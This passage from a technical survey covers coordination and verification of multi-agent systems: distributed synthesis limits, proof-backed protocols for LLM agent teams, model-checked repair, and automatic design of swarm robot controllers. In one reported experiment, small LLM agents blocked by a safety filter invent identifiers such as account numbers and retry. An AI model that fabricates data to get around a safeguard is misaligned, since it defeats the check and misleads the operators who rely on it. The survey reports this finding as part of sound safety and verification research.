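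B's controller can use only what B has observed, which is the same whether the light shows 0 or 1. B therefore gives the same output in both cases, and that output is wrong in one of them. A's controller cannot help, because nothing A does reaches B. If B tosses a coin, it is right half the time, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten random lights in a row. More memory or intelligence would not help. A channel that takes one step to deliver a message would help only if B were allowed to answer one step later.

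A coordinator can sometimes complete a task despite missing information. Bansal and colleagues describe a device that, after a start command, accepts only one of two commands, 0 or 1, and the coordinator cannot see which. The coordinator can keep the system running by always offering both.

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (1990) that no algorithm can decide, for every formula and every communication structure, whether there are controllers that satisfy the formula. The problem is undecidable even for two members that receive separate inputs from the environment and cannot communicate.

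The proof turns such a pair into a test of whether a computer program ever stops. Each member receives a private signal and must then start printing the program's run step by step. The formula compares the two printouts whenever one member is exactly one step behind the other. Neither member knows when this happens, so the only safe strategy for both is to print the true run. If the formula also requires the run to end, suitable controllers exist only if the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

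Software can still test larger and larger controllers, and it will eventually find a finite solution if one exists. Otherwise the search may never end, and there is no general method for deciding when to abandon it.

Pnueli and Rosner showed that the problem remains decidable for pipelines, in which only the first member receives input from the environment and each member passes information to the next. Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe found the exact boundary between decidable and undecidable communication structures in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (2005). The problem is decidable if the members can be ranked so that each knows at least as much as those below it, and undecidable if two members can each learn something from the environment that the other cannot. The example with the light is decidable, since A knows everything B knows, and the software would correctly report that no solution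 exists. Decidable cases can still be impractical to solve, since the worst-case time for a pipeline is a tower of exponentials that gets taller with each added member.

Limiting the length of the run makes the problem decidable, but it remains hard. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues studied this case in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). Their agents share a score, the environment is random instead of hostile, and each agent receives its own observations. Deciding whether the agents can reach a given average score within a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This means the problem is as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

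The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of decisions, because a policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations an agent might receive. Suppose each agent has two possible observations, two actions and five decisions, and makes its first decision before observing anything. There are then 31 such sequences, so each agent has 2³¹ possible policies, about two billion. With ten decisions, the number of policies per agent has 308 digits.

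A single agent has just as many policies, but it can work out the best action for each sequence of observations separately, because it knows which one it has seen. With two agents, A's best action depends on what B will do, which depends on observations A has not seen. The agents therefore have to choose their actions for all the sequences together. Pnueli and Rosner's proof relies on the same difficulty, since each member has to act correctly without knowing what inputs the other has received.

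### Checking agents that already exist

Developers often need to know whether a team of language-model agents they have already built is safe. This is verification, which is usually easier than synthesis because the controllers are given. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement, and concludes that composing agents puts verification in a harder complexity class. For a single agent, the time to check a fixed property grows polynomially with the size of its model. For several agents running at once, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of their separate models, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The difficulty arises because the numbers of states multiply, so five agents with 100 states each have ten billion joint states.

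A developer can use alternating-time temporal logic to ask what some of the agents could bring about together, whatever the others do. If every agent sees the whole state, the time needed to answer is polynomial in the size of the combined model. If agents have incomplete information and remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable. Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case for language-model agents, which do not see one another's internal reasoning. Perfect memory is less realistic, since a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. With a fixed memory limit, the number of strategies is finite, so the problem is decidable, but there may be far too many to check.

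| Problem | Every member sees the whole state | Members see different things |
|---|---|---|
| Find controllers for a temporal-logic formula | Doubly exponential in the formula's length | Undecidable in general |
| Find the best policies for a fixed number of steps | Polynomial | NEXP-complete |
| Check what a group of agents can force | Polynomial in the combined model | Undecidable with perfect memory |

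Practical tools avoid these problems by checking something simpler. The survey includes two studies of multi-agent verification, and both merge the agents into a single automaton. The tool AgentProof checks workflow graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but the graph has to be fixed in advance. Many language-model agents decide their next step during the run, so a check beforehand cannot cover the whole plan.

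### Restricting the problem

These limits all concern the worst case, and a common reply is that designers can avoid it by using a less expressive specification language. The millisecond planning times for 12 robots support this. Some languages for message protocols guarantee that a local program exists for every participant.

Djeumou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Control of Heterogeneous Swarms Subject to Graph Temporal Logic Specifications*, synthesise controllers from formulas that constrain the share of the swarm in each place. Each agent moves at random, with probabilities that depend on its current place and the time, so it does not need to observe the others. Computing these probabilities takes time that is polynomial in the number of places, exponential in the size of the specification, and independent of the number of agents. Djeumou and colleagues simulated swarms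 of thousands of agents. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the formula holds only for the expected shares, as with the switching rates for two sites.

A restricted language does not prevent mistakes in the specification. Djeumou and colleagues illustrate their language with a rule that whenever a place has a density below 0.3, at least two neighbouring places must exceed 0.6 within three steps. Two places cannot each hold more than 60% of a swarm, so the swarm can obey only by keeping the density at 0.3 or above. If the rule applied to four places, it would be unrealisable, because together they would need at least 120% of the swarm.

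Restricting the language helps much less when members have private information. The formula in the light example is about as simple as a formula can be, but it is still impossible to satisfy. Bansal and colleagues allowed devices to take actions that their coordinator could not see. To find a controller, they had to translate the specification into one about visible actions only. Even if the original is in GR(1), the translation may not be, so they had to use a slower, general synthesis tool. The fast swarm methods also restrict the problem so that no member needs to know what another has seen. Where that is unrealistic, designers can add communication, as Moarref and Kress-Gazit do with their waiting points, but the proof then depends on the messages arriving.

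### Whether a weaker controller with a proof is worth having

These restrictions can also reduce performance. In *Improved Swarm Engineering*, Harwell and Gini (2020) ask whether a heuristic controller that performs well on many problems but has no guarantees is more useful than a rigorously derived one that performs relatively poorly. They answer that it depends on the application and the people involved, and that a controller's actual performance in an environment matters more than how well adapted it is on paper.

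This seems right for tasks such as collecting litter, where an occasional failure does little harm and tests can measure average performance. It is less convincing where one failure could injure someone, because ruling out rare failures by testing takes very many runs. Even then, a proof is useful only if its assumptions hold on the real machines, as the collisions under central control showed.

Designers can also choose to prove only the most important property. Chen and colleagues' robots use an ordinary controller to move towards their goals and a filter proven to prevent collisions. The robots may get stuck, but they will not collide as long as they carry out their commands.

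The same division of labour may work less well for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues report an experiment by Sah and others in which two small open-weight models handled customer transactions. A filter blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the filter blocked them, they often invented identifiers such as account numbers and tried again. Nobody has replicated these figures, and stronger models may be better at finding a permitted alternative.

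## Protocols for language-model agents derived from one global workflow

We can prove properties of the messages that agents exchange, even though we can't prove that a language model will answer correctly. Like other concurrent programs, teams of agents can get stuck, for instance when two agents wait for each other. Tests often miss these errors because the errors depend on timing. A team may finish a hundred trial runs and then get stuck in the next one because a tool responded slightly later than usual.

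Projection, which derives a separate program for each agent from one description of the whole team's work, can rule out such errors before the agents run. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, open-source software that uses this method. Developers who build teams by hand in LangGraph, AutoGen or CrewAI may start from a similar plan, but Bollig and colleagues know of no such framework that proves its agents will not deadlock.

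### From one workflow to four programs

A ZipperGen workflow consists of messages, actions, conditionals and loops. An action is anything an agent does by itself, such as calling a language model, running a tool or asking a person. ZipperGen treats each action as a black box whose inputs and outputs have known types, such as text or a number. Every conditional and loop has an owner, the one agent that evaluates its condition.

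One example in the paper has four agents:

1. The planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs review.
2. If it does, the planner sends it to a human reviewer, who sends a critique to the orchestrator. If not, the planner records that there was no review.
3. In both cases, the planner then sends the plan to the executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator writes a summary from the result and any critique.

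ZipperGen goes through the workflow once for each agent and keeps only that agent's part. A message becomes a "send" in the sender's program and a "receive" in the recipient's, and doesn't appear in any other agent's program. An action goes into the program of the agent that performs it. The steps in each program stay in their original order.

Conditionals take more work. ZipperGen lists every agent that takes part in any branch, and the owner sends each of them the outcome, yes or no. These agents wait for that message and then follow the same branch as the owner. Loops work the same way, with a new message before every round and another when the loop ends.

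For the example, this gives the following programs:

| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan. Send yes or no to the reviewer and the orchestrator. If yes, send the reviewer the plan; if no, record that there was no review. Send the executor the plan. |
| Reviewer | Wait for yes or no. If yes, receive the plan, review it and send the orchestrator a critique. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the orchestrator the result. |
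| Orchestrator | Wait for yes or no. If yes, receive the critique. Receive the result. Write the summary. |

The developer never wrote the yes-or-no messages, which Bollig and colleagues call control messages. The executor receives none because its job is the same either way. Each control message carries a tag that ordinary messages cannot contain, so no agent can confuse the two.

Ordinary code runs these programs and calls a language model only when an action needs one. The model may write a bad plan, but the code will still send it.

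### Why the agents need control messages

Without control messages, a programmer might let each agent process whichever message arrives first. In the example, the planner sends the plan to the executor immediately after sending it to the reviewer, so the executor may finish before the reviewer has opened the plan. The orchestrator would then process the result before the critique, which the workflow does not allow. A control message signals that a critique is coming, so the orchestrator waits for it.

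Bollig and colleagues use a small loop to show that cleverer local programs cannot always avoid the extra messages. Agent A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and agent B has to perform one step for every toss. If A gets heads, heads and tails, B should take three steps.

Only A can see the coin, and the workflow contains no message to B. B can't tell a run of three tosses from a run of thirty, so any stopping rule it follows will be wrong for some sequence of tosses. ZipperGen makes A send "continue" before each round and "stop" at the end, which takes four messages for three rounds.

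B is in the same position as the agent that could not see the light, except that B can wait for a message. ZipperGen sends the outcome of each decision to everyone involved, which also avoids the undecidable question of whether agents could manage with the information they have. This requires extra messages, some of which a cleverer design might not need.

### What the proofs cover

Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs do what the global workflow describes. Every complete run of the workflow can also happen when the agents run separately. Conversely, deleting the control messages from any complete run of the separate agents leaves a run that the workflow allows. They also prove that there is no deadlock, meaning that the agents can continue to the end from any point they can reach. They checked all the results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

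The proof is difficult because agents do not move from one stage to the next together. For example, the executor may have finished while the reviewer is still reading. The central result, the Zipper lemma, shows that the agents still in the earlier stage can always complete it in a way that is consistent with what the others have already done.

The guarantee therefore covers the order of messages, the match between the types that agents send and expect, and the absence of deadlock. It applies to every workflow that passes ZipperGen's type checks, whatever the language models answer. It can also protect human oversight, because if the workflow requires a person's approval before an agent uses a tool, the derived programs keep that order.

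The proofs do not cover whether the answers are true, the tools work or the team completes its task. They also assume that every loop eventually ends. If a call to a language model never returned, other agents would be left waiting, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts for future work. Freedom from deadlock means only that the agents can continue, and a badly written scheduler could still fail to give one of them its turn.

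In another of their examples, two language models assess a patient's notes separately, then compare verdicts until they agree or reach a maximum number of rounds. The derived programs ensure that the second model is always told whether there will be another round, but the models may still agree on the wrong diagnosis.

### Session types and choreographies

Projection is much older than language-model agents. In multiparty session types, a programmer writes a global type, which lists who sends what kind of message to whom. Software projects it onto a local type for each participant and then checks the participants' programs against these types. These programs must be supplied separately, whereas ZipperGen produces them.

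Session types also restrict what one can project. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) defines projection as a partial function, so some global types have no projection. Projection usually fails because a participant does not learn about a choice. For example, a warehouse should send the buyer a parcel number if the buyer accepts a quote, and do nothing if the buyer declines. Unless someone informs the warehouse of the decision, its two behaviours cannot be merged into one local type, and projection fails. The programmer then has to add a message, whereas ZipperGen would add it automatically.

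Choreographic programming is closer to ZipperGen because it starts from a complete global program and derives a program for each participant. Many choreographic languages accept a choice only if the programmer has included messages that announce it. HasChor, a Haskell library for choreographic programming, instead broadcasts the value of the condition, as ZipperGen does.

Whether a protocol works also depends on how messages are delivered. In *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability*, Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso (2025) describe a participant Q that should receive a message from P and then one from R. This works if Q has a separate queue for each sender. If Q has a single inbox and must read it in order, R's message may arrive first and block P's. Another protocol in the paper works with single inboxes but fails with separate queues, so neither arrangement is safer for every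 protocol.

ZipperGen's proofs assume a separate queue for each pair of sender and recipient. If a developer instead gave the orchestrator a single inbox that it had to read strictly in order, the deadlock could return, because the executor's result might arrive before the critique.

The alternative to projection is to write the local programs first and then check whether they work together. *Sound and Complete Characterisations of Liveness by Multiparty Global Protocols* (Pischke and Yoshida, 2026) proves that this bottom-up approach and top-down projection accept exactly the same programs if the requirement is liveness, meaning that every waiting participant is eventually served. Researchers had often assumed that the bottom-up approach accepts more programs, because projection fails for some protocols.

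Liveness is stronger than the absence of deadlock. If P keeps sending messages to Q forever while R waits for a message from P, some agent can always act, but R never gets to act.

The equivalence holds under three conditions:

- The type checker must accept a program that can handle more kinds of message than the protocol uses.
- The global type must be balanced, so that no participant with a part still to play can be left out for ever.
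- The software must use the most powerful of four known projection algorithms.

Pischke and Yoshida prove it with an algorithm that reconstructs a global type from any live set of local types. Their result covers a single conversation in which each sender waits until the recipient receives the message. ZipperGen's agents use queues, so the result does not directly apply to them.

Since the two approaches accept the same programs in this setting, they differ mainly in how much computation they need. Projection takes polynomial time for most realistic protocols. Checking local types together is PSPACE-complete, and it becomes undecidable once messages can wait in queues. On a protocol with ten participants, projection took 1.8 milliseconds and a bottom-up model checker took 1.83 seconds. The checker took about 190 milliseconds even on the simplest two-participant protocols, probably in large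 part to start up, so small examples are a poor comparison of the two methods.

This gives developers a reason to write down the global protocol even if they could build the same agents without it. No general method exists for verifying agent teams, but Dantas and colleagues regard checking the agents' message protocols with session types as a tractable part of the problem.

### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

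Writing a global workflow still requires someone to understand the job. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this task to a language model and uses a model checker to find its mistakes. The language model writes each agent's part directly rather than by projection, so nothing guarantees that the parts fit together until the checker has examined them.

The model takes a task description in English and lists the agents, the channels between them, and the lock-protected resources that only one agent may use at a time. It then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a language for describing algorithms. When an agent could decide either way, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the program includes both options.

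The model checker TLC explores every order in which the agents might act and every decision they might make. It checks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or unread messages left over at the end. If it finds a violation, it outputs the sequence of steps that led to it. The model uses this counterexample to repair the program, and the cycle repeats until TLC finds no violations.

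In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. The model checker TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst had answered each researcher's request for figures and stopped work. The reviewer then asked one researcher for a revision, and the researcher requested new figures that nobody was there to supply. The reviewer was waiting for the researcher, and the editor was waiting for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst stays available until every researcher has finished. After another repair of the same kind, TLC examined 7.7 million states without finding an error.

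Xia and colleagues tried the method on 48 tasks (16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty), with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the protocols. All 48 protocols eventually passed. Thirty (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, and none needed more than four repairs. The first draft passed for 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. TLC checked each final protocol in less than a minute.

Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. Every protocol that used only locks passed immediately, including one for seven agents, probably because the model could apply the textbook solution of taking locks in a fixed order. The mistakes came from protocols that combined messages with retries and conditional steps, where no standard solution covers every case.

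Verification covers only a bounded model, as in the robot examples. TLC normally allowed at most three messages to wait in a channel. Xia and colleagues repeated the check with limits of five and seven on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four passed again, and the fifth did not finish within five minutes at any of the three limits. When a check took too long, the language model sometimes simplified the protocol, for example by leaving out retries, so TLC verified less than the original task required.

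### Whether verified protocols coordinate better

Verified protocols led to fewer coordination failures than unverified ones in the most direct comparison available. Xia and colleagues ran each of 15 tasks with a protocol that had passed TLC and one that had failed, under otherwise identical conditions. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 19 of 135 runs (14.1%) with the verified protocols, compared with 42 of 135 (31.1%) with the unverified ones. Agents using the verified protocols also completed more of their objectives, averaging 82.1% compared with 72.6%.

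The comparison overstates what a developer would gain on an average task, because the unverified protocols were all known to be faulty. For 30 of the 48 tasks, the first draft was already correct, so checking it would have changed nothing. If failures fell by the same 17 percentage points on all 18 tasks that needed repair, the average drop across all 48 would be about six points.

The benefit was smallest when the tools worked and grew when Xia and colleagues made them fail. In a software task, the flawed protocol allowed a developer agent to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent to do the reverse. It also let the reviewer leave too early. Both versions completed every objective when there were no faults. With two faults, the repaired version still completed every objective, while the flawed one completed 70.8%. Neither version deadlocked in nine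 runs, but TLC had shown that the flawed one could, so those runs alone would have been poor evidence that it was safe.

Xia and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on how to make agents follow a protocol. Its 3,456 runs covered all 48 tasks, two models, three levels of tool failure and four arrangements, with three repetitions of each combination. In one arrangement, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that does not fit the protocol's list of channels and resources. In another, a central mediator controls all communication and locks. Prompt-only agents receive the protocol as instructions but have no monitor, and chat-only agents must organise themselves in a shared chat room. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per arrangement.

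| Arrangement | Average objectives completed | Runs with every objective completed | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Chat only | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Prompt-only and monitored agents both received the verified protocol, so the difference in their results comes from enforcement. In the chat room, 61.2% of tool calls conflicted with another agent's use of a resource. The chat-room agents had no protocol, channels or locks, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the three.

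Enforcement mattered more with a weaker model. When GPT-5 nano replaced GPT-5 mini, average completion fell by about 15 points with a monitor or mediator and by 30 to 36 points without one. Models stronger than GPT-5 mini may need less enforcement, but the experiment did not test them.

### Why verified teams still get stuck

The monitored agents still deadlocked or livelocked in 8.8% of runs, even though TLC had found no deadlock in their protocols. TLC had verified a particular order of steps, but the agents received that order only as part of their prompts. The monitor checks whether an agent may use a channel or lock, but not whether it does so in the right order. An agent that takes two permitted locks in the wrong order can therefore recreate the deadlock that the repair had removed. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's place in its program and rejecting steps that come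 too early.

ZipperGen largely avoids this problem because ordinary code controls the order of messages. However, the mediator also imposed strict control, and although it had the fewest deadlocks, it completed every objective in only 44.7% of runs because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. A ZipperGen workflow would probably have the same weakness unless its developer included a branch for each likely failure. ZipperGen's guarantee is stronger than TraceFix's, but there is less evidence of how useful it is because Bollig and colleagues have not compared it with other systems on practical tasks.

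None of these experiments included protocols written by human experts. People can also write correct protocols, and for familiar problems a simple rule may be enough. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each agent needs two forks to eat, so if they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

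With default instructions and no communication, deadlock rates ranged from 25% of runs for GPT-5.2 to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in 13% of runs. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari told the Gemini agents that even-numbered philosophers should reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left, none of the 20 runs deadlocked. Three rounds of discussion before each move had the same effect, but one round made almost no difference.

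With no deadlocks in twenty runs, the true deadlock rate could still be as high as 16%. The benchmark also counts as a deadlock any moment when all the forks are taken and no agent has two, even though the agents could still put their forks down. But the drop from 90% is too large to be due to chance. It came from a rule that people worked out decades ago, so derived and machine-checked protocols should help most where there is no well-known rule, as in TraceFix's tasks with many messages and retries.

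### Checking workflow graphs for gaps

Developers who keep their hand-designed workflows can at least check them for simpler mistakes. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph from a LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK program and checks it for structural defects. In one example, an agent sorts emails and drafts replies, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for ordinary emails to the sending step. Replies to urgent emails are sent, while replies to ordinary ones remain drafts, with no error message. A test that used only urgent emails would miss this defect.

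Xavier and colleagues found structural defects in five of 18 workflows, including two dead ends like the one above and a brainstorming team that could never reach its exit. Ten of the 18 had no step at which a person could intervene, though Xavier and colleagues judged that at least one of these posed so little risk that it may not have needed such a step.

The results show that the tool can find such defects. They can't be used to estimate how common the defects are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the 18 workflows themselves and deliberately included known mistakes. Even a random sample of 18 would have been too small to give a useful rate, since five out of 18 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to just over half.

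Projection would prevent only some of these defects. A ZipperGen workflow cannot contain a step that someone forgot to connect, because each statement leads to the next. A developer can still leave out human approval or write a loop that never ends, which would violate an assumption of the proofs. In LangGraph, Agentproof identifies the steps that involve a person by looking for the word "human" in their names, so it would miss a step called "manager approval".

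### Correct coordination with a wrong result

A team can follow its protocol perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Bollig and colleagues saw this when they let language models write ZipperGen workflows during a run. The models had to split an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. In half the cases the problem included a division by zero, in which case the instructions defined the result of the whole calculation as 0.

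ZipperGen accepted all ten of GPT-4.1's workflows at the first attempt, and all ran to the end, but only six gave the right answer. The other four applied the rule to the division alone and returned −10 instead of 0. GPT-4.1 mini needed about four attempts per workflow but got nine of ten right. Three weaker models never produced a workflow that ZipperGen accepted. Ten cases per model are too few to rank the models, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. The type checks and proofs would miss the same error whichever model made it, because the messages were in order and every number was where it should be.

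People can make similar mistakes when they write the workflow. In the example with the planner and the reviewer, the executor does not wait for the critique, which goes to the orchestrator and affects only the final summary. Bollig and colleagues intended this, but a developer who expected the executor to wait for the reviewer's approval would get four correctly derived programs that might carry out a dangerous plan while the reviewer was still reading it.

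Data can also go out of date while an agent is working. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June from a shared record and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books the flight for the 14th, although no agent is stuck and every message has the right type.

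Khan constructed this example, but also reproduced a related fault in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another. Databases have long had ways to prevent such faults, and Khan tested two of them with language-model agents. Locking the shared record while the model worked raised the cost by a factor of up to 2.3. Checking for changes just before saving, and repeating the work if there were any, used about 8% more tokens on one task and had no measurable overhead on the others. Repeating the work is safe only if the agent has not yet done anything irreversible, so a booking agent would have to check for changes before paying for the flight.

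## How search methods build individual controllers from a group score

Derivation, synthesis and projection all start from something precise enough to reason about, such as an equation, a formula or a workflow. For search, the designer supplies only a score for the whole group and a simulator, and an algorithm tries out controllers until it finds one that scores well. Nobody has to know why that controller works. But the only evidence for it is its average score in simulation, which guarantees nothing about how the group will behave.

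### Design as optimisation

*AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) uses search to program groups of 20 e-puck robots. The designer fixes the general form of the controller and leaves some of its settings open. An algorithm then fills in the settings, copies the controller into every simulated robot, runs the group and computes the score. It uses the scores so far to choose the next settings, and repeats this until it has run a set number of simulations.

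In one of their tasks, the robots have two minutes to gather on a black spot 60 centimetres across, in an arena of about five square metres. The arena also has a white spot, and a lamp stands outside the arena on the side nearer the black spot. The score is the number of robots on the black spot, added up over every moment, so if all the robots arrive together after one minute and stay, they get half the maximum.

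This score lets the algorithm tell better controllers from worse ones from the start. The black spot covers about 6% of the floor, so if 20 robots wander at random, about one will be on it at any time, and a slightly better controller will put two there. If the score counted only the moments when all 20 robots were on the spot, nearly every early controller would get zero and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them. Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, calls this the bootstrapping problem.

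A second problem is deception, in which the score leads the search to a mediocre solution and keeps it there. Suppose the score is the share of robots in the largest cluster. A controller that forms four tight clusters does fairly well. The clusters can merge only if robots leave them, but a small change that makes robots leave will usually lower the score at first. Designers can often avoid both problems by building their knowledge of the task into the score, though the result then depends on their expertise. Novelty search instead selects controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones.

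Francesca and colleagues allowed 200,000 simulations per task, which corresponds to about nine months of continuous operation by a real swarm. A cluster of 400 processor cores finished them in two hours and 20 minutes.

### Evolving a neural network

EvoStick is a typical form of neuro-evolution that Francesca and colleagues defined as a benchmark for other methods. Its controller is a very small neural network with 24 inputs and two outputs. Eight inputs come from proximity sensors, eight from light sensors and three from floor-colour sensors. The other five summarise what the robot can detect of its neighbours within 70 centimetres. The outputs set the speeds of the two wheels ten times a second.

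There are no layers in between, so each wheel's speed depends on a weighted sum of the readings. A large positive weight between a proximity sensor on the left and the left wheel, for example, speeds up that wheel near an obstacle and turns the robot away to the right. The whole network consists of 50 numbers, which evolution sets as follows:

1. Create 100 networks with random numbers between −5 and 5.
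2. Score each network in ten simulations.
3. Keep the best 20 unchanged.
4. Replace the other 80 with altered copies of the best 20, made by adding a random amount (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1) to every number.
5. Return to step 2 with the new set of 100.

Each round takes 1,000 simulations, so the budget allows about 200 rounds. At the end, EvoStick tests the final 100 networks again and selects the one with the highest average score. The retest matters because a network that ranks first out of 100 on only ten runs probably got there partly by luck.

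These settings are typical of the field. Francesca and Birattari (2016) found in *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* that most studies evolve about 100 controllers at a time and test each one about ten times. Some methods also evolve the network's structure. EvoStick's network has a fixed structure and no memory, so the same readings always produce the same wheel speeds.

### Assembling ready-made behaviours

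In modular design, a person writes a set of behaviours once, and an algorithm combines them for each new task. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *AutoMoDe*, introduced the best-known family of such methods. The first member of the family, Vanilla, has 12 modules:

| Behaviours | Conditions for switching |
|---|---|
| Explore the arena | The floor is black |
| Stop | The floor is grey |
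| Move towards the light | The floor is white |
| Move away from the light | There are many neighbours |
| Move towards neighbours | There are few neighbours |
| Move away from neighbours | A fixed probability |

Vanilla assembles these into a probabilistic finite state machine. Each state is one behaviour, and each link to another state has one condition. The robot carries out its current behaviour for a tenth of a second, then checks the conditions on the outgoing links. If one is met, the robot follows that link to the next state. If several are met, it picks one at random. A machine can have up to four states, each with up to four outgoing links. The algorithm also tunes numbers such as the strength of attraction or the probability of switching.

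Francesca and colleagues illustrate the format with a two-state machine that would suit the gathering task. In the first state, the robot moves towards its neighbours. When it detects black floor, it switches to the second state and stops. In each later step it has a 25% chance of returning to the first state, and it also returns if it detects grey floor.

On the black spot, a robot running this machine stands still for four steps on average and then returns to the first state, where it moves towards its neighbours for one step, detects the black floor and stops again. Robots on the spot therefore move about a fifth of the time, which lets them shuffle together and make room for others.

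An obvious weakness of the machine is that nothing in it leads the robots to the black spot, so if they find one another on grey floor they can stay there and score nothing. Replacing attraction with movement towards the light should help, because the black spot is on the lamp's side of the arena. A person can see this by reading the machine, but an algorithm has to find it by trying such replacements and comparing the scores.

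The search cannot test every possible controller, because there are more than 10¹⁷ ways to connect four states, even without the numerical settings. Gauci and colleagues had only 194,481 controllers and could test them all.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Running 2,000 machines 100 times each would use up the whole budget of 200,000 simulations, mostly on machines that were clearly bad after the first few runs. Vanilla avoids this with an algorithm called F-race, which draws a set of machines at random, runs them all from the same starting positions, and ranks them. It then runs and ranks the remaining machines from new starting positions. After each step, it drops any machine that does significantly worse than at least one other in a statistical test. The race ends when one machine is left or the budget runs out.

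Ranks are useful here because some starting positions are easier than others. A machine that scores well from an easy position may still rank last in the set.

F-race only chooses among the machines it drew at the start, so Vanilla never improves a machine. Its successor, Chocolate, uses iterated F-race, which runs a series of races. The first race works as in Vanilla, but for each later one the algorithm draws new machines that are likely to resemble the survivors of the previous race, so the search concentrates on promising designs. Francesca and colleagues developed Chocolate, which has the same modules and limits as Vanilla, after people assembling those modules by hand had done better than Vanilla.

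### Behaviour trees

Ligot, Kuckling and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, presented Maple, which connects Chocolate's modules with behaviour trees instead of state machines and changes nothing else. Behaviour trees come from video games. At regular intervals, a signal called a tick starts at the root and passes down the branches to conditions and actions. Each of these returns success, failure or "running", which determines where the nodes above send the tick next.

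Two kinds of node, selectors and sequences, are enough to rebuild most of the gathering machine. A selector tries its branches in order until one does not fail. If its first branch is the condition "the floor is black" and its second is attraction, the robot moves towards its neighbours until it reaches the black spot, and the selector then succeeds. A sequence moves on to its next branch after each success. If this selector is the first branch of a sequence, the second could be another selector that keeps the robot still until the floor is grey. The sequence then starts again.

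Behaviour trees suit robots that carry out plans, because an action such as "pick up the cup" can succeed or fail. Swarm behaviours such as attraction have no natural end, so in Maple they always return "running" and a condition has to end each one, as in the example. Maple therefore uses only part of what behaviour trees can express. Each behaviour here has a single condition that ends it, whereas a robot in the state machine could leave the stopped state in two ways.

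Ligot and colleagues compared Maple and Chocolate on gathering and foraging. Maple found satisfactory solutions with fewer simulations, but on one of the tasks it could not produce solutions as complex as Chocolate's. They also tried several other tree structures, none of which beat Maple's on both tasks. An advantage of trees is that every branch is itself a valid tree, so an algorithm can cut and move branches without breaking the controller.

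The search algorithm and the form of the controller are separate choices, and researchers have tried several combinations. *AutoMoDe-Pomodoro* (2022), for instance, applies evolution to AutoMoDe's state machines.

| Method | Form of controller | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | Neural network | Evolution |
| FnnStick | Neural network | F-race |
| Vanilla | State machine | F-race |
| Chocolate | State machine | Iterated F-race |
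| Pomodoro | State machine | Evolution |
| Maple | Behaviour tree | Iterated F-race |

### Why a restricted design may transfer better

The case for modules rests on the bias-variance trade-off in statistics. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie roughly along a straight line. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten points exactly, but it fits the noise as well as the trend and may be far off between and beyond the points. A new set of measurements would give a very different curve, so the polynomial has high variance. A straight line misses most of the points slightly and is biased if the true relationship is curved, but it usually predicts new measurements better.

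In automatic design, the simulator corresponds to the measurements, and its differences from reality correspond to the noise. Real e-pucks, for example, measure the distance to their neighbours imprecisely, and the error depends on battery level and lighting. A neural network can map any sensor reading to any wheel speed, so evolution may settle on weights that work only with the simulated sensor. A state machine can only combine prewritten general-purpose behaviours, which leaves fewer ways to exploit such details.

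If this is right, neural networks should do better than modules in simulation but worse on real robots. Ligot and colleagues call such a reversal a rank inversion, and researchers observed one when they compared EvoStick with Vanilla and Chocolate.

Vanilla and EvoStick also use different search algorithms, but Vanilla's algorithm, F-race, does not explain its advantage. Francesca and colleagues tested this with FnnStick, which uses F-race to optimize EvoStick's neural network. FnnStick did about as well as EvoStick at gathering and somewhat worse at foraging, both in simulation and on robots.

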